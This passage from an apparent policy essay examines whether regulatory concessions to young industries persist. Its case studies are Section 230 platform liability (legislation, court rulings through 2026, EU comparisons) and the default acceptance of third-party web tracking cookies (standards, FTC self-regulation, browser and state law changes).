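In Freitas-Groff's study, more than 60 percent of the policies that barely failed were still not law a century later. An exemption that voters narrowly approve is likely to stay, but so is the ordinary rule if they narrowly reject the exemption. These figures therefore don't show that concessions are especially hard to remove. A legislator who refuses a concession because it might become permanent should expect the refusal to last as well.

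The Affordable Care Act is a demanding law that survived a major repeal campaign. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, identify only three such campaigns against domestic measures of Congress since 1900, partly by looking for sharp peaks in the number of newspaper articles that mention both "Congress" and "repeal". The campaign against the Act failed in Congress in 2017. The campaign against Prohibition succeeded in 1933, fourteen years after the states had ratified the ban on alcohol. The third targeted a clause in a 1947 labour law that lets states pass right-to-work laws, which labour unions oppose. The Democratic Party called for the repeal of all or part of that law in nine platforms between 1948 and 1980, but the clause remains in force.

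Three cases chosen for their intensity can't establish a repeal rate, but they show that a law may survive years of organised, well-publicised opposition. Old restrictions are sometimes repealed, though. Ragusa and Birkhead's list of major repeals includes the Glass-Steagall Act, which had separated ordinary banking from investment banking since the 1930s.

The survival rates are similar, but they don't measure the harm done while a law was in force, so they can't show whether one kind of mistake is worse than the other. A strict rule may prevent an industry from forming, which leaves no companies to campaign against the rule and no customers who know what they are missing. A mistaken concession leaves people with injuries or losses they may complain about, but it also creates companies with a reason to defend it.

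### Fading attention or sunk investment

Coate and Morris's model implies that a policy gains defenders because firms invest to benefit from it. Freitas-Groff studied 800 policies from state ballot measures and did not find evidence that policies build their own support. This is evidence against sunk investment as a general explanation of why laws last. It is weaker evidence about regulatory concessions, because ballot measures cover all kinds of subjects and many give companies no reason to invest. An average over all 800 policies could hide a strong effect among the few that do give companies a reason to invest.

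The two explanations lead to opposite predictions about how an industry's growth affects its concessions. If concessions last because nobody is paying attention, growth should make them easier to reopen, because it brings more customers, more injured people and more news coverage. If they last because firms have invested in them, growth should make them harder to end, because the firms have more to lose and more money to spend.

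Both forces could also affect the same concession, with publicity forcing a review and the industry's resources determining its outcome. The outcomes of reviews can help separate these possibilities. If reviews are common and usually lead to narrowing or withdrawal, inattention was the main obstacle to change. If legislators repeatedly review a concession and leave it intact, either the industry is strong enough to keep it or the concession deserves to stay.

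The best remedy also depends on the explanation. If a concession has been forgotten, a compulsory review after ten years would help by making legislators reconsider it. If the problem is that companies have invested in reliance on the concession, ten years may be too late, and a review would do more good before they have built their products around it. Announcing the review in advance might also help. Maltzman and Shipan point out that people who expect a law to change will not invest in complying with it, and by the same reasoning a company that doubts a concession will last has less reason to depend on it.

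## Liability shields for internet platforms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, protects American websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Donald Trump and Joe Biden have both called for its repeal, and members of both parties have introduced bills to amend or end it. Yet Congress has narrowed the shield just once, in 2018, which suggests that concessions don't last only because people stop paying attention to them. Judges have made most of the other changes, and they widened the shield before they began to narrow it.

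### Moderation and growth as reasons for the law

American libel law distinguishes publishers from distributors. A newspaper can be liable for a libel in a reader's letter it prints, while a bookshop is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what was in the book. In 1991 a federal court in New York treated CompuServe, an online service that did not review the material on its forums, much like a bookshop.

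Four years later, in Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy, a New York state court treated CompuServe's competitor Prodigy as a publisher. An anonymous user of Prodigy's financial bulletin board had accused a brokerage firm of fraud. Prodigy marketed itself to families, screened messages for offensive language and appointed people to enforce its rules. The judge held that this control made it responsible for what appeared on the board. The ruling left a company that removed some offensive posts at greater legal risk than one that removed none.

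Two congressmen, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, drafted a response, which the House adopted in August 1995 by 420 votes to 4. The final law, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, contains two protections in subsection (c). A court may not treat a service or its users as "the publisher or speaker" of information provided by someone else. A service is also not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. The shield has never covered federal criminal law, intellectual property or communications privacy. A company also remains liable for content it helped to create, though it is unsettled whether this includes text written by an AI model.

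Congress found that online services had "flourished, to the benefit of all Americans, with a minimum of government regulation". It wanted to promote their "continued development" and preserve a market it already called vibrant. This is an argument for leaving a healthy young industry alone, which is weaker than the claim that ordinary rules would destroy it.

Congress also wanted to remove disincentives for tools that block and filter material. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reviewed this history in August 2026 in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (FindLaw). It concluded that Congress was particularly concerned about rulings that punished a service for removing only some offensive posts. Section 230 is therefore only partly an infant-industry concession, because a rich company would face the problem in the Prodigy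 case as much as a poor one. Congress set no expiry date for the protection, no condition that would end it and no compulsory review.

### How the shield came to cover companies that knew

Congress had not mentioned distributors, so it was unclear whether a service that knew about a libel could still be liable for it, as a bookshop could. The case that settled this began in April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing. Someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with jokes about the attack and told buyers to call "Ken" at the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. Zeran received threatening calls, at one point about every two minutes. AOL removed the first advertisement after he complained, but others appeared. He sued, arguing that AOL was liable as a distributor because it had known about the posts and acted too slowly.

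In 1997 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, ruled against the plaintiff in Zeran v. America Online. It held that Section 230 protects distributors as well as publishers, because libel law treats a distributor as a type of publisher. The court also reasoned that a service that became liable on receiving a complaint would have to investigate each one or simply delete the post. With so many posts, the service would usually delete them, and anyone who disliked a statement could get it removed by complaining.

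Other courts followed Zeran v. America Online, so a company that knows a user's post is libellous and leaves it up is now as safe from a libel suit as one that has never seen it. The Zeran court also came closer than Congress had to arguing that the industry needed protection because it was young, writing of the threat that lawsuits posed to speech in a "new and burgeoning Internet medium". Much of what platforms value in Section 230 comes from the courts' reading of it, which judges could revise without a new law. In 2020 Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that the Supreme Court should consider whether that reading was correct.

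### The footnote on fragility

A federal court directly addressed the industry's maturity in 2008, in a case against Roommates.com, a site that matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for one. The site required subscribers to state their sex and sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose their preferences from menus. Fair housing groups sued it for discrimination. In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, Kozinski (2008) wrote for the Ninth Circuit majority that the company had helped to develop the answers by requiring them. It therefore lost its protection for the questions and menus but kept it for a box in which users could write whatever they liked.

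In footnote 15, Kozinski wrote that the internet was "no longer a fragile new means of communication" that overzealous enforcement could easily smother. He argued that it had become a dominant means of commerce, so courts had to be careful not to exceed the immunity Congress had provided. Otherwise, they would give online businesses an unfair advantage over competitors that had to obey generally applicable laws.

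In the footnote, Kozinski used the industry's maturity only as a reason not to extend immunity beyond the statute's text. The protection Congress had granted remained in place. Under Zeran, a platform that received a complaint about a user's post was still not liable for leaving it up.

A comment that Stanford published in May 2008 disputed the footnote's facts, arguing that the internet was still fragile because online sales were well under 10 percent of retail activity. But an industry with a small share of sales can still afford lawyers. Google alone made a profit of about $4 billion in 2007. Roommates.com was much smaller, and its later history supports the case for the shield. After about eight years of litigation, the Ninth Circuit held in 2012 that the housing laws did not apply to the choice of a roommate, so the company had done nothing unlawful.

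### One law that narrowed the shield

Congress narrowed Section 230 in response to Backpage, a classified advertising site that carried advertisements for sex, some of them offering trafficked children. In 2016 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against the site by young women trafficked through it as minors, largely because of Section 230. Two years later Congress passed the amendment, known as FOSTA, by 388 votes to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate.

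FOSTA allows trafficking victims to bring federal civil claims against a website if the conduct behind the claim breaks the federal trafficking law. It also allows some state prosecutions for trafficking and promoting prostitution. Congress left the protection for good-faith removal of content intact. In a statement published with the law, Congress said it never meant Section 230 to protect sites that unlawfully promote prostitution. It therefore presented the change as a clarification and did not claim that the industry had outgrown the shield.

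FOSTA quickly affected lawful services but had less effect in court. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements in March 2018, before the president had signed the bill. Federal agents seized Backpage under existing laws in April, five days before he signed it. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office reported that prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal offence only once. The following year the Ninth Circuit held in a case against Reddit that a victim can use the civil exception only if the website itself knowingly broke the trafficking law, a condition few websites meet.

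### Repeal bills and separate duties

Several politicians have tried to end Section 230 altogether. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, proposed repeal in 2020 and again in 2021. Mitch McConnell, who then led the Senate, combined repeal with $2,000 pandemic payments in a bill of December 2020. In May 2024 the leading Republican and Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published a draft that would have ended the section at the end of 2025. In December 2025 Graham and the Democratic senator Richard Durbin proposed ending it two years after their bill became law. None of these five proposals has become law, and a complete search would find more.

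Presidents have also failed to change Section 230. Trump issued an executive order on platforms' moderation in May 2020, but Biden revoked it within a year. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not repeal the law, but Congress overrode the veto.

Critics of the law disagree about whether its replacement should make platforms remove more content or less, which is probably one reason for the deadlock. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* reports that some liberals say the section lets platforms ignore hate speech and extremism, while conservatives have complained that it protects platforms that censor them. A repeal date would pressure both sides to compromise, but they would first have to agree to set one, and the industry can lobby against both the date and any replacement.

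Congress has found it easier to create a new duty than to amend Section 230. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal duty took effect in May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. The Act does not change Section 230 or let the person in the image sue a platform that ignores the request. But for these images, it creates a legal duty that begins with a complaint, the kind of duty the Zeran court had rejected.

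The STOP CSAM Act would go further by letting victims of child sexual exploitation sue online services that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse or hosted images of it. Durbin and the Republican senator Josh Hawley got it into a proposed package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill, Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. The House version does not contain it, according to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026), and negotiators had not published a final text by December 5, 2026. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*, expected a vote in the week beginning December 7.

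The Chinese edition of the article on the negotiations, *美國國防授權法案協商中的 STOP CSAM Act 與端對端加密* (2026), explains that companies could not use Section 230 to limit victims' suits under the STOP CSAM Act. A victim could claim actual losses or $300,000, and could sue at any time. A company accused of knowingly or recklessly hosting images could defend itself by proving that it removed them in time after learning of them. If Congress passes the bill in this form, it will be the second statute in thirty years to narrow the shield, and its exception, like the first, will cover a single kind of sexual crime.

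### Courts move from posts to product design

While Congress argued, plaintiffs looked for claims that did not depend on a user's post. Lemmon v. Snap, decided in 2021, was an early success. The parents of boys who had died in a high-speed car crash sued Snap, arguing that a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the case continue because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product, not as the publisher of anyone's message.

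It is harder to decide whether the same reasoning applies to recommendations, because a recommendation is both a design choice and a way of publishing someone else's content. The Supreme Court took up the question in Gonzalez v. Google. The family of a student killed by Islamic State attackers in Paris in 2015 argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. In May 2023 the Court declined to interpret Section 230, and so did not review the concession, because it thought the family had little or no valid claim under the anti-terrorism law even without the shield.

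Lower courts have since disagreed about whether Section 230 protects platforms' recommendations. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a choking "challenge" that TikTok had recommended. The Third Circuit reasoned that a platform's selection of videos is its own expression. Section 230 shields platforms only from claims over information provided by others, so it did not bar claims based on the recommendation. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 did bar a suit over Facebook's algorithms by the daughter of a man murdered in a church by a white supremacist. The Supreme Court refused to hear her appeal.

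The shield is still strong where a complaint is mainly about posts. In May 2026 the Supreme Court let stand a ruling that protected Twitter, now X, from federal claims and some product liability claims over child sexual abuse images, according to Mealey's *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (2026). State courts have been more receptive to complaints about addictive design. MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026) reports that the highest court of Massachusetts allowed the state to sue Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over design features. Meta asked the Supreme Court to take that case in August 2026, after filing a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) earlier that month in a similar dispute with Nevada. A trial in Los Angeles had already ended in a verdict against Meta and Google for harming a young woman's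 mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked the judge in June to overturn the verdict under Section 230.

### The ruling and settlement of August 2026

The largest group of addiction cases is in federal court in California. Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) puts their number at more than 3,000. The trial judge allowed some of the claims to continue but found that Section 230 barred others. Meta appealed parts of that decision immediately, although a defendant normally has to wait until its case is over.

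Defendants with immunity from suit, such as some government officials, have a right to avoid the trial itself. They can appeal at once rather than wait for the case to end, because winning after a trial would come too late to protect that right. A defense to liability protects a defendant only from losing, so an appeal at the end is enough. Meta argued that Section 230 gave it a right to avoid trial, citing the provision that "no cause of action may be brought" under an inconsistent state law.

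On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit disagreed and dismissed the appeal. The judges read the sentence as displacing conflicting state laws, according to the opinion published by FindLaw. The sentence was not in the original House bill, and the negotiators who added it had described their changes as minor. The judges thought it would be surprising if those changes had created a rare form of immunity. They also said Congress knows how to grant immunity from suit in plain words, as it did for people and companies that supply vaccines in an emergency. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion about Section 230 in 2016.

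A trial judge can still dismiss a case early under Section 230, and the Ninth Circuit did not decide which design features the section covers. But a company that fails to get an early dismissal will usually have to hand over evidence and go through a trial before it can appeal. For a website with little money, that cost may matter more than the final judgment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the result absurd and accused the judges of ignoring the 2008 Roommates.com decision, in which the full court said that the section must also protect websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". That opinion therefore supports both the argument that the internet has matured and the argument that it needs protection from litigation.

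A jury trial of claims against Meta by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026. Eight days later, 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia announced a settlement. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing. It also accepted age verification, more parental controls, an independent auditor, and limits on teenagers' daily and night-time use.

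The settlement did not change Section 230 or bind other companies, and other lawsuits against Meta and its competitors can continue. But it led to product design rules that Congress had not enacted, and its price shows how much Meta thought it had at risk despite the shield. The Ninth Circuit's ruling may have strengthened the states' position by letting the trial go ahead, although Meta could have had many other reasons to settle.

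### What judges can change and what they cannot

Courts have revisited Section 230 more often than Congress has, partly because judges have to decide the cases people bring, while a committee chair can ignore a bill. Injured people can therefore reopen the concession without public attention or a majority in Congress, and lawyers who work for a share of the damages make this easier. Masnick and Beadon's *section 230*, a collection of articles on the technology site Techdirt, includes the complaint that courts have "chipped away" at the law so steadily that it has lost much of its usefulness.

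Judges have fewer options than Congress, however. They can decide that the 1996 law does not cover recommendations, but they cannot set a 48-hour deadline for removing an image or limit the shield to small companies. Their decisions also differ from place to place, so until the Supreme Court settles the question, a recommendation that exposes a platform to a lawsuit in Pennsylvania may be protected in Virginia. And because courts rule on past conduct, a company may be liable for a design it had reason to think was protected. Congress can give companies notice by delaying a law's start date, though it applied FOSTA's changes to past conduct too.

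### Shields with conditions: copyright and the European Union

Section 230 excludes intellectual property, so Congress dealt separately with users who upload other people's songs and films. In 1998 it created a safe harbor, which protects a company only while it meets certain conditions. A website that hosts users' files does not owe damages for their copyright infringement if it removes material promptly after a proper complaint. It must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. A user who thinks a complaint is mistaken can object, and the website can then restore the material unless the copyright owner sues.

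A person who complains about a copied song has a remedy that a person who complains about a libel does not. This is probably because the music and film industries were organised and could bargain with the internet companies, while future victims of libel could not. This fits Coate and Morris's point that a concession is harder to keep when it hurts a group that can also lobby.

Even these organised opponents have struggled to change the bargain. In May 2020, after a review of more than four years, the US Copyright Office concluded that the balance had tilted against copyright owners, in part because courts had made the conditions too easy to meet. It advised Congress to clarify the law but did not recommend wholesale changes. Congress passed no law based on the report in the years that followed.

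The European Union chose one conditional rule for nearly all illegal content. Under a directive of 2000, a company that hosts users' material is not liable for it unless the company knows the material is illegal and fails to act quickly. Governments may not require hosts to monitor everything users post. When the EU replaced these rules with the Digital Services Act in 2022, it kept both protections and added duties. Hosts must now provide a way to report illegal content and explain their decisions to remove it. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, reduce them and pay for independent audits. They face fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

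The EU had already narrowed the exemption for copyright in 2019. Large services that share users' videos and music must now try to obtain licences and to prevent users from uploading works that the owners have identified. Services less than three years old with annual turnover under €10 million have lighter duties, though those with more than 5 million monthly visitors must also try to stop users from re-uploading removed works. These lighter duties resemble the temporary help that Mill had in mind.

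The European legislature has openly made hosts more responsible for how their services work while keeping their protection for users' posts, a change American courts have made case by case. Its task was easier than Congress's would be, because European hosts already had to act on illegal content they knew about and the new law could build on that duty, whereas Congress would first have to overturn Zeran.

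### The case for keeping the shield

Defenders of Section 230 deny that it was ever mainly a concession to a young industry. EFF points out that it also covers community message boards, small internet providers and people who host comments on their blogs or forward an email. None of them could afford years of litigation. If they risk a lawsuit for every disputed post they leave up, they will remove lawful speech to be safe or stop accepting comments. This harms users, who may not be consulted before a post is removed.

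Copyright, where complaints do have legal force, provides some evidence for this. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) examined a sample drawn from more than 100 million removal requests. They judged nearly 30 percent to be of questionable validity, and in about one case in 25 the material did not match the work the sender claimed to own. Libel would probably be harder to handle, because a website can compare two songs but usually cannot tell whether an accusation of fraud is true. Craigslist's response to FOSTA, which was to close a whole section of mostly lawful advertisements, also supports the defenders.

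The need to protect small sites does not by itself justify giving Meta the same shield. Congress could keep the present rule for small services and require large ones to act on complaints, with size thresholds like those in Europe. EFF argues that legal risk grows with the volume of posts, so a large platform has at least as much reason as a small one to remove too much. If so, the industry's maturity is irrelevant, because the problem Congress addressed in 1996 gets bigger as companies grow. But a large platform also earns more from those posts and can spread the cost of checking complaints across them, and the biggest American companies already check complaints in Europe.

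The defenders' argument is strongest for the claims that courts still block, such as those that would require a company to judge disputed posts, because that duty gives the company a reason to delete them. A court or legislature could require companies to let teenagers switch off night-time notifications without giving up much of what the shield protects, since this does not involve judging any post.

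## Tracking of web users by default

From the start, browsers allowed advertisers to track users from site to site, and no federal law prohibited it. In the late 1990s, the US government chose to leave online privacy to the industry. Unlike websites' protection from lawsuits over their users' posts, this concession required no act of Congress, so its critics have no law to repeal. They must instead persuade a legislature to write a new rule or a browser maker to change a setting. In the United States, some browser makers have restricted tracking more than Congress has.

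Whether this was a concession depends on which industry the web is compared with. Congress had already barred cable television companies (in 1984) and video shops (in 1988) from disclosing customers' viewing without their consent, so web advertisers faced lighter rules than either. Mail-order firms, however, freely traded lists of what their customers bought, so the web had no special privilege over them. Video shops seem the closer match, since the pages people read reveal much the same things as the films they rent.

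### How one company follows a reader across the web

By itself, a web server has no way to link two page requests from the same browser, which makes it hard to build a shopping basket. In 1994 Netscape, which made the leading early browser, solved this problem with the cookie, a short piece of text that a site sends to the browser and the browser returns on each later visit.

A single web page often loads material from several companies. *HTTP Cookies* (Kristol, 2001) explains how this lets an advertising company track a person across sites. Suppose a woman opens a news site, and her browser fetches an advertisement from an advertising company's server. The server sends the advertisement with a cookie containing the number 5817. This is a third-party cookie, because it comes from a company whose site she did not choose to visit. The next day she reads about an illness on a health site that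 uses the same advertising company. Her browser sends the number back, usually with the address of the page, and the company learns that one browser visited both sites. After a few months it may have a long list of what she reads. It does not know her name, but if she gives her name to a shop that shares it with the company, the company can attach it to the whole list.

A web user can prevent this tracking if her browser lets her refuse the cookies, but few people change the setting. Kristol records that Dwight Merriman of the advertising company DoubleClick told the engineers writing the cookie standard in 1997 that "99% of the population will see no reason to change the default". In a 2001 measurement, users rejected fewer than 1 percent of cookies. The economists Johnson, Shriver and Du later found that only 0.23 percent of ads were shown to people who had used the American advertising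 industry's opt-out scheme.

These figures could mean that people do not mind tracking, do not know about it, or find the controls too awkward. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and sites, and by most estimates a majority refused. Many people who put up with tracking when refusing takes effort will evidently refuse it if asked.

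### A standard that browser makers ignored

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an open body whose volunteers write technical standards for the internet. In December 1995 it set up a small group, led by David Kristol of Bell Labs, to write precise rules for cookies. The group was barely aware of advertising networks when one member, Koen Holtman, realized that third-party cookies could be used to build profiles. The group therefore wrote that browsers should refuse these cookies. A browser could offer an option to accept them, but it had to be off by default. The IETF published the rules as a standard, RFC 2109, in February 1997.

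The group had essentially finished the text after seven months, and approval took another seven. Kristol recalls that advertising networks barely existed when the work began and were common by the time it ended. DoubleClick incorporated in January 1996. Many of the networks had come to depend on third-party cookies and protested as soon as the standard appeared. Coate and Morris's model predicts such resistance, because firms that have invested on the basis of a permissive rule will fight to keep it. In this case the resistance took little more than a year to develop.

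Merriman argued that turning the cookies off by default effectively banned them. Yaron Goland of Microsoft added that small sites that depended on advertising might close, which would make the web less diverse. Supporters of the standard replied that the networks could still sell and deliver advertisements, and would lose only the ability to choose them by tracking users across sites.

Netscape and Microsoft continued to accept third-party cookies by default, and the IETF had no power to stop them. Kristol explained that both companies were giving their browsers away while selling server software to businesses that wanted targeted advertising. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a legal study, repeats this explanation. Kristol was defending his own work, and the companies did have a technical reason to hesitate, because their browsers handled the new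 cookie format differently and the IETF did not publish a corrected standard until October 2000. But the format had little to do with the default, since Netscape gave users a way to refuse third-party cookies without adopting the rest of the standard, and left it switched off.

### Washington leaves privacy to the industry

In July 1997 the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which argued that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. Regulations, it said, were likely to be "outmoded by the time they are finally enacted" because technology was changing so fast. On privacy, the administration expected companies to disclose what they collected, so that customers could choose sites they trusted. It promised to "reevaluate this policy" if this failed, but set no date for doing so and no test of failure. President Clinton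 issued a directive telling agencies to follow the framework (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997), but a later president could drop the directive without asking Congress.

The administration and Congress were less patient about children. In 1998 Congress required websites to obtain a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13.

For adults, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, judged whether self-regulation worked. In July 1999 the FTC found that few commercial sites followed fair practices widely recognised since the 1970s, but still thought legislation "not appropriate at this time". Ten months later a divided commission asked for a law. Its new survey found that 97 percent of randomly chosen sites collected personal data, but only 20 percent had policies that addressed all four practices it looked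 for (notice, choice, access to one's own data, and security), according to WilmerHale's *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law*.

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* objected that this measure hid rapid progress. The share of randomly chosen sites that disclosed anything about privacy had risen from 14 percent in 1998 to 88 percent, and 41 percent met the survey's standards for notice and choice. Swindle was right about the trend, but the survey recorded what sites promised, and neither side knew how many sites kept their promises.

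The commission turned to advertising networks in July 2000. Eight of them, including DoubleClick, had formed the Network Advertising Initiative and handled more than 90 percent of the business. They promised to tell people about profiling, let them opt out, and keep identifiable medical and financial details out of their profiles. The second part of the FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) praised the scheme but still asked for "backstop legislation", because a voluntary scheme could not bind the rest of the industry, new entrants or members who left. Swindle dissented again, arguing that the majority wanted to burden a whole industry because of a few companies it could not identify. Another commissioner, Thomas Leary, worried that people who refused profiling would enjoy free services at the expense of those who accepted it.

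The proposed law might not have changed the default. The commission thought there was a good case for giving the networks' scheme a safe harbor, and that scheme let networks track users for anonymous profiles until the users objected. The opt-out was stored as a cookie, so users who deleted their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted the opt-out.

Congress did not pass a privacy law, and in October 2001 the commission's new chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped its request for one. According to the FTC (2001), he accepted that there were good arguments for such a law but said it was "too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation". Under a recent financial privacy law, customers had received large numbers of notices that they could barely understand. He would instead increase the commission's resources for privacy by half and enforce existing law, including by holding companies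 to their own privacy promises.

Regulators who enforce companies' promises can penalize a company that misleads people about tracking, but usually not one that tracks them openly. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million after it bypassed the default settings of Apple's Safari browser to place tracking cookies. The FTC based its case on Google's assurance to Safari users that those settings would keep them from being tracked.

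### How far officials relied on fragility

In its 1997 framework, the White House argued that regulation could harm the young internet, but it did not extend this argument to privacy. It feared that state and local taxes could "stifle the development of Internet commerce" and that unnecessary content rules could "cripple the growth and diversity of the Internet". On privacy it argued almost the reverse, that people would not be comfortable doing business online unless somebody protected their data.

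The *Privacy Report* from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, does mention the industry's youth. Its introduction praises a 1995 plan for avoiding "inflexible regulation" at an "early stage" in the development of the information infrastructure, but also warns that neglecting privacy could slow the infrastructure's growth.

Later officials relied more on the industry's economic condition. In May 2000, during the boom, Swindle warned that the costs of a law could "severely stifle the thriving New Economy". By October 2001 the boom was over, and Chief Marketer's *FTC Chairman Calls for Moderate Privacy Agenda* (2001) quotes Muris as saying that "the slowing of the growth of the Internet" made it important to understand what a law would cost. This is the closest any of these officials came to saying that the industry was too weak for privacy rules. Such rules did have real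 costs. Swindle cited a lawyer's estimate that the children's privacy rules would cost each of her clients $60,000 to $100,000 a year, and press reports that some small sites had stopped serving children. But officials treated both the boom and the slump as reasons to wait, so the state of the industry could not show when to stop waiting.

The industry has since matured by most standards. American internet advertising revenue grew from $4.6 billion in 1999, a figure cited in the first part of the FTC's *Online Profiling*, to about $259 billion in 2024. Congress has still not passed a general privacy law. A House committee approved a bill in 2022 by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it.

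In 2017, Congress voted to cancel a telecommunications regulator's rule requiring internet providers to get customers' consent before using their browsing histories for advertising. The consent requirement had not yet taken effect. Opponents of the rule used the lenient treatment of websites as an argument for treating providers the same way, saying it was unfair to hold them to a stricter standard than Google and Facebook.

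The FTC's reports of 2000 do not count as a review under the definition used here, because the commission was only advising Congress. It came closer to a review in August 2022, when it opened a proceeding on whether to write its own rules for commercial surveillance. It had not proposed any rules by the time a new president took office in January 2025.

### Consent in Europe

A 2002 EU directive required sites to tell users about cookies and let them refuse. A 2009 amendment changed the legal default by requiring consent before a site stored a cookie, unless the cookie was necessary for a service the user had asked for. At first many sites displayed a notice and treated continued browsing as consent. Stricter data protection rules took effect in 2018, and in 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that a pre-ticked box was not valid consent.

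European law no longer allowed sites to track users by default, but it left the wording and layout of the consent request to companies that wanted people to say yes. The result was the cookie banner. In a 2020 study, Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British sites and found that only about 12 percent met the minimum legal conditions they tested. In an experiment with 40 people, they also found that removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. In January 2022 the French regulator announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because refusing cookies on their sites took more clicks than accepting them.

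### Do Not Track

A browser could also send its user's tracking preference to every site, so that no site needed to ask. FTC staff endorsed this idea in December 2010, and the main browsers soon offered a setting called Do Not Track, which sent each site a short request not to track the user. American law did not require anyone to obey it. Advertising trade groups promised in 2012 to honour such requests from browsers, but the promise broke down when Microsoft announced that its next browser would send them by default. The advertisers objected that a default did not express the user's choice, although they had long treated people who left their settings unchanged as accepting tracking.

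The standards group working on the signal closed in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted it. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year, and Mozilla had removed it from Firefox by early 2025.

### Browser makers change the default themselves

Blocking a cookie, unlike sending a request, does not require the advertiser's cooperation. From its launch in 2003, Safari refused most cookies from companies whose sites the user had never visited, and in March 2020 Apple began blocking all third-party cookies by default. Mozilla planned a similar change to Firefox in 2013 but postponed it after advertisers protested. Firefox began blocking known trackers by default in 2019, and in 2022 Mozilla confined each cookie to the site where the browser had received it, so companies could no longer use the cookie to link visits to different sites. Apple and Mozilla had then done for their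 own users roughly what RFC 2109 had asked of every browser in 1997.

Google's Chrome has about two-thirds of the world market, so its default matters most. In January 2020 Google said that it would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years, once it had built replacements that revealed less about each person. It then postponed the change three times. Rival advertising companies complained that they would lose their main source of data while Google could still see what people did on its search engine and YouTube. Britain's competition authority took up the complaint, and in 2022 Google made binding promises to it about how the change would proceed. In July 2024 Google abandoned the plan and said it would ask users to choose instead. In April 2025 it dropped that prompt as well, so Chrome continued to accept the cookies unless a user changed the settings. Google retired most of the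 replacements that October.

Kristol's explanation of what happened in 1997 fits much of this. Apple earns most of its money by selling devices, and Google by selling advertising. Mozilla is harder to explain, because most of its income comes from Google, which pays to be the search engine in Firefox. Competition law also played a part in Google's case, since a dominant company may weaken its rivals by protecting its users' privacy.

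These changes were possible because no law set the default. Apple could block third-party cookies in Safari on its own, but it could not have ended Section 230 for the whole industry. A company can also reverse such a change or, like Google, announce one and never make it. Blocking cookies does not end tracking, because advertisers can still recognise people by their logins or by distinctive features of their devices.

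### Laws aimed at the browser

In 2018 California became the first state to pass a broad privacy law. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had collected enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the ballot, and he agreed to withdraw it if the legislature passed a law first, which it did within a week. Californians can now tell companies not to sell their data or share it for targeted advertising. About twenty states had broad privacy laws by 2025. These laws narrow the concession, but companies may still track most adults until they object.

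About a dozen of these states also require companies to obey an opt-out signal from the browser, such as the Global Privacy Control. The signal works much as Do Not Track did, except that a company can be penalised for ignoring it. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that California had brought partly over its alleged failure to obey such signals.

Users of the biggest browsers have generally needed an add-on to send the signal. A California law signed in October 2025 requires every browser to include an easy-to-find setting for sending it from January 1, 2027. The law does not require browser makers to turn the setting on by default, so Merriman's remark about the 99 percent may still apply. But people who use the setting will be able to refuse tracking once instead of site by site, and browser makers may find it simpler to offer it throughout the country.

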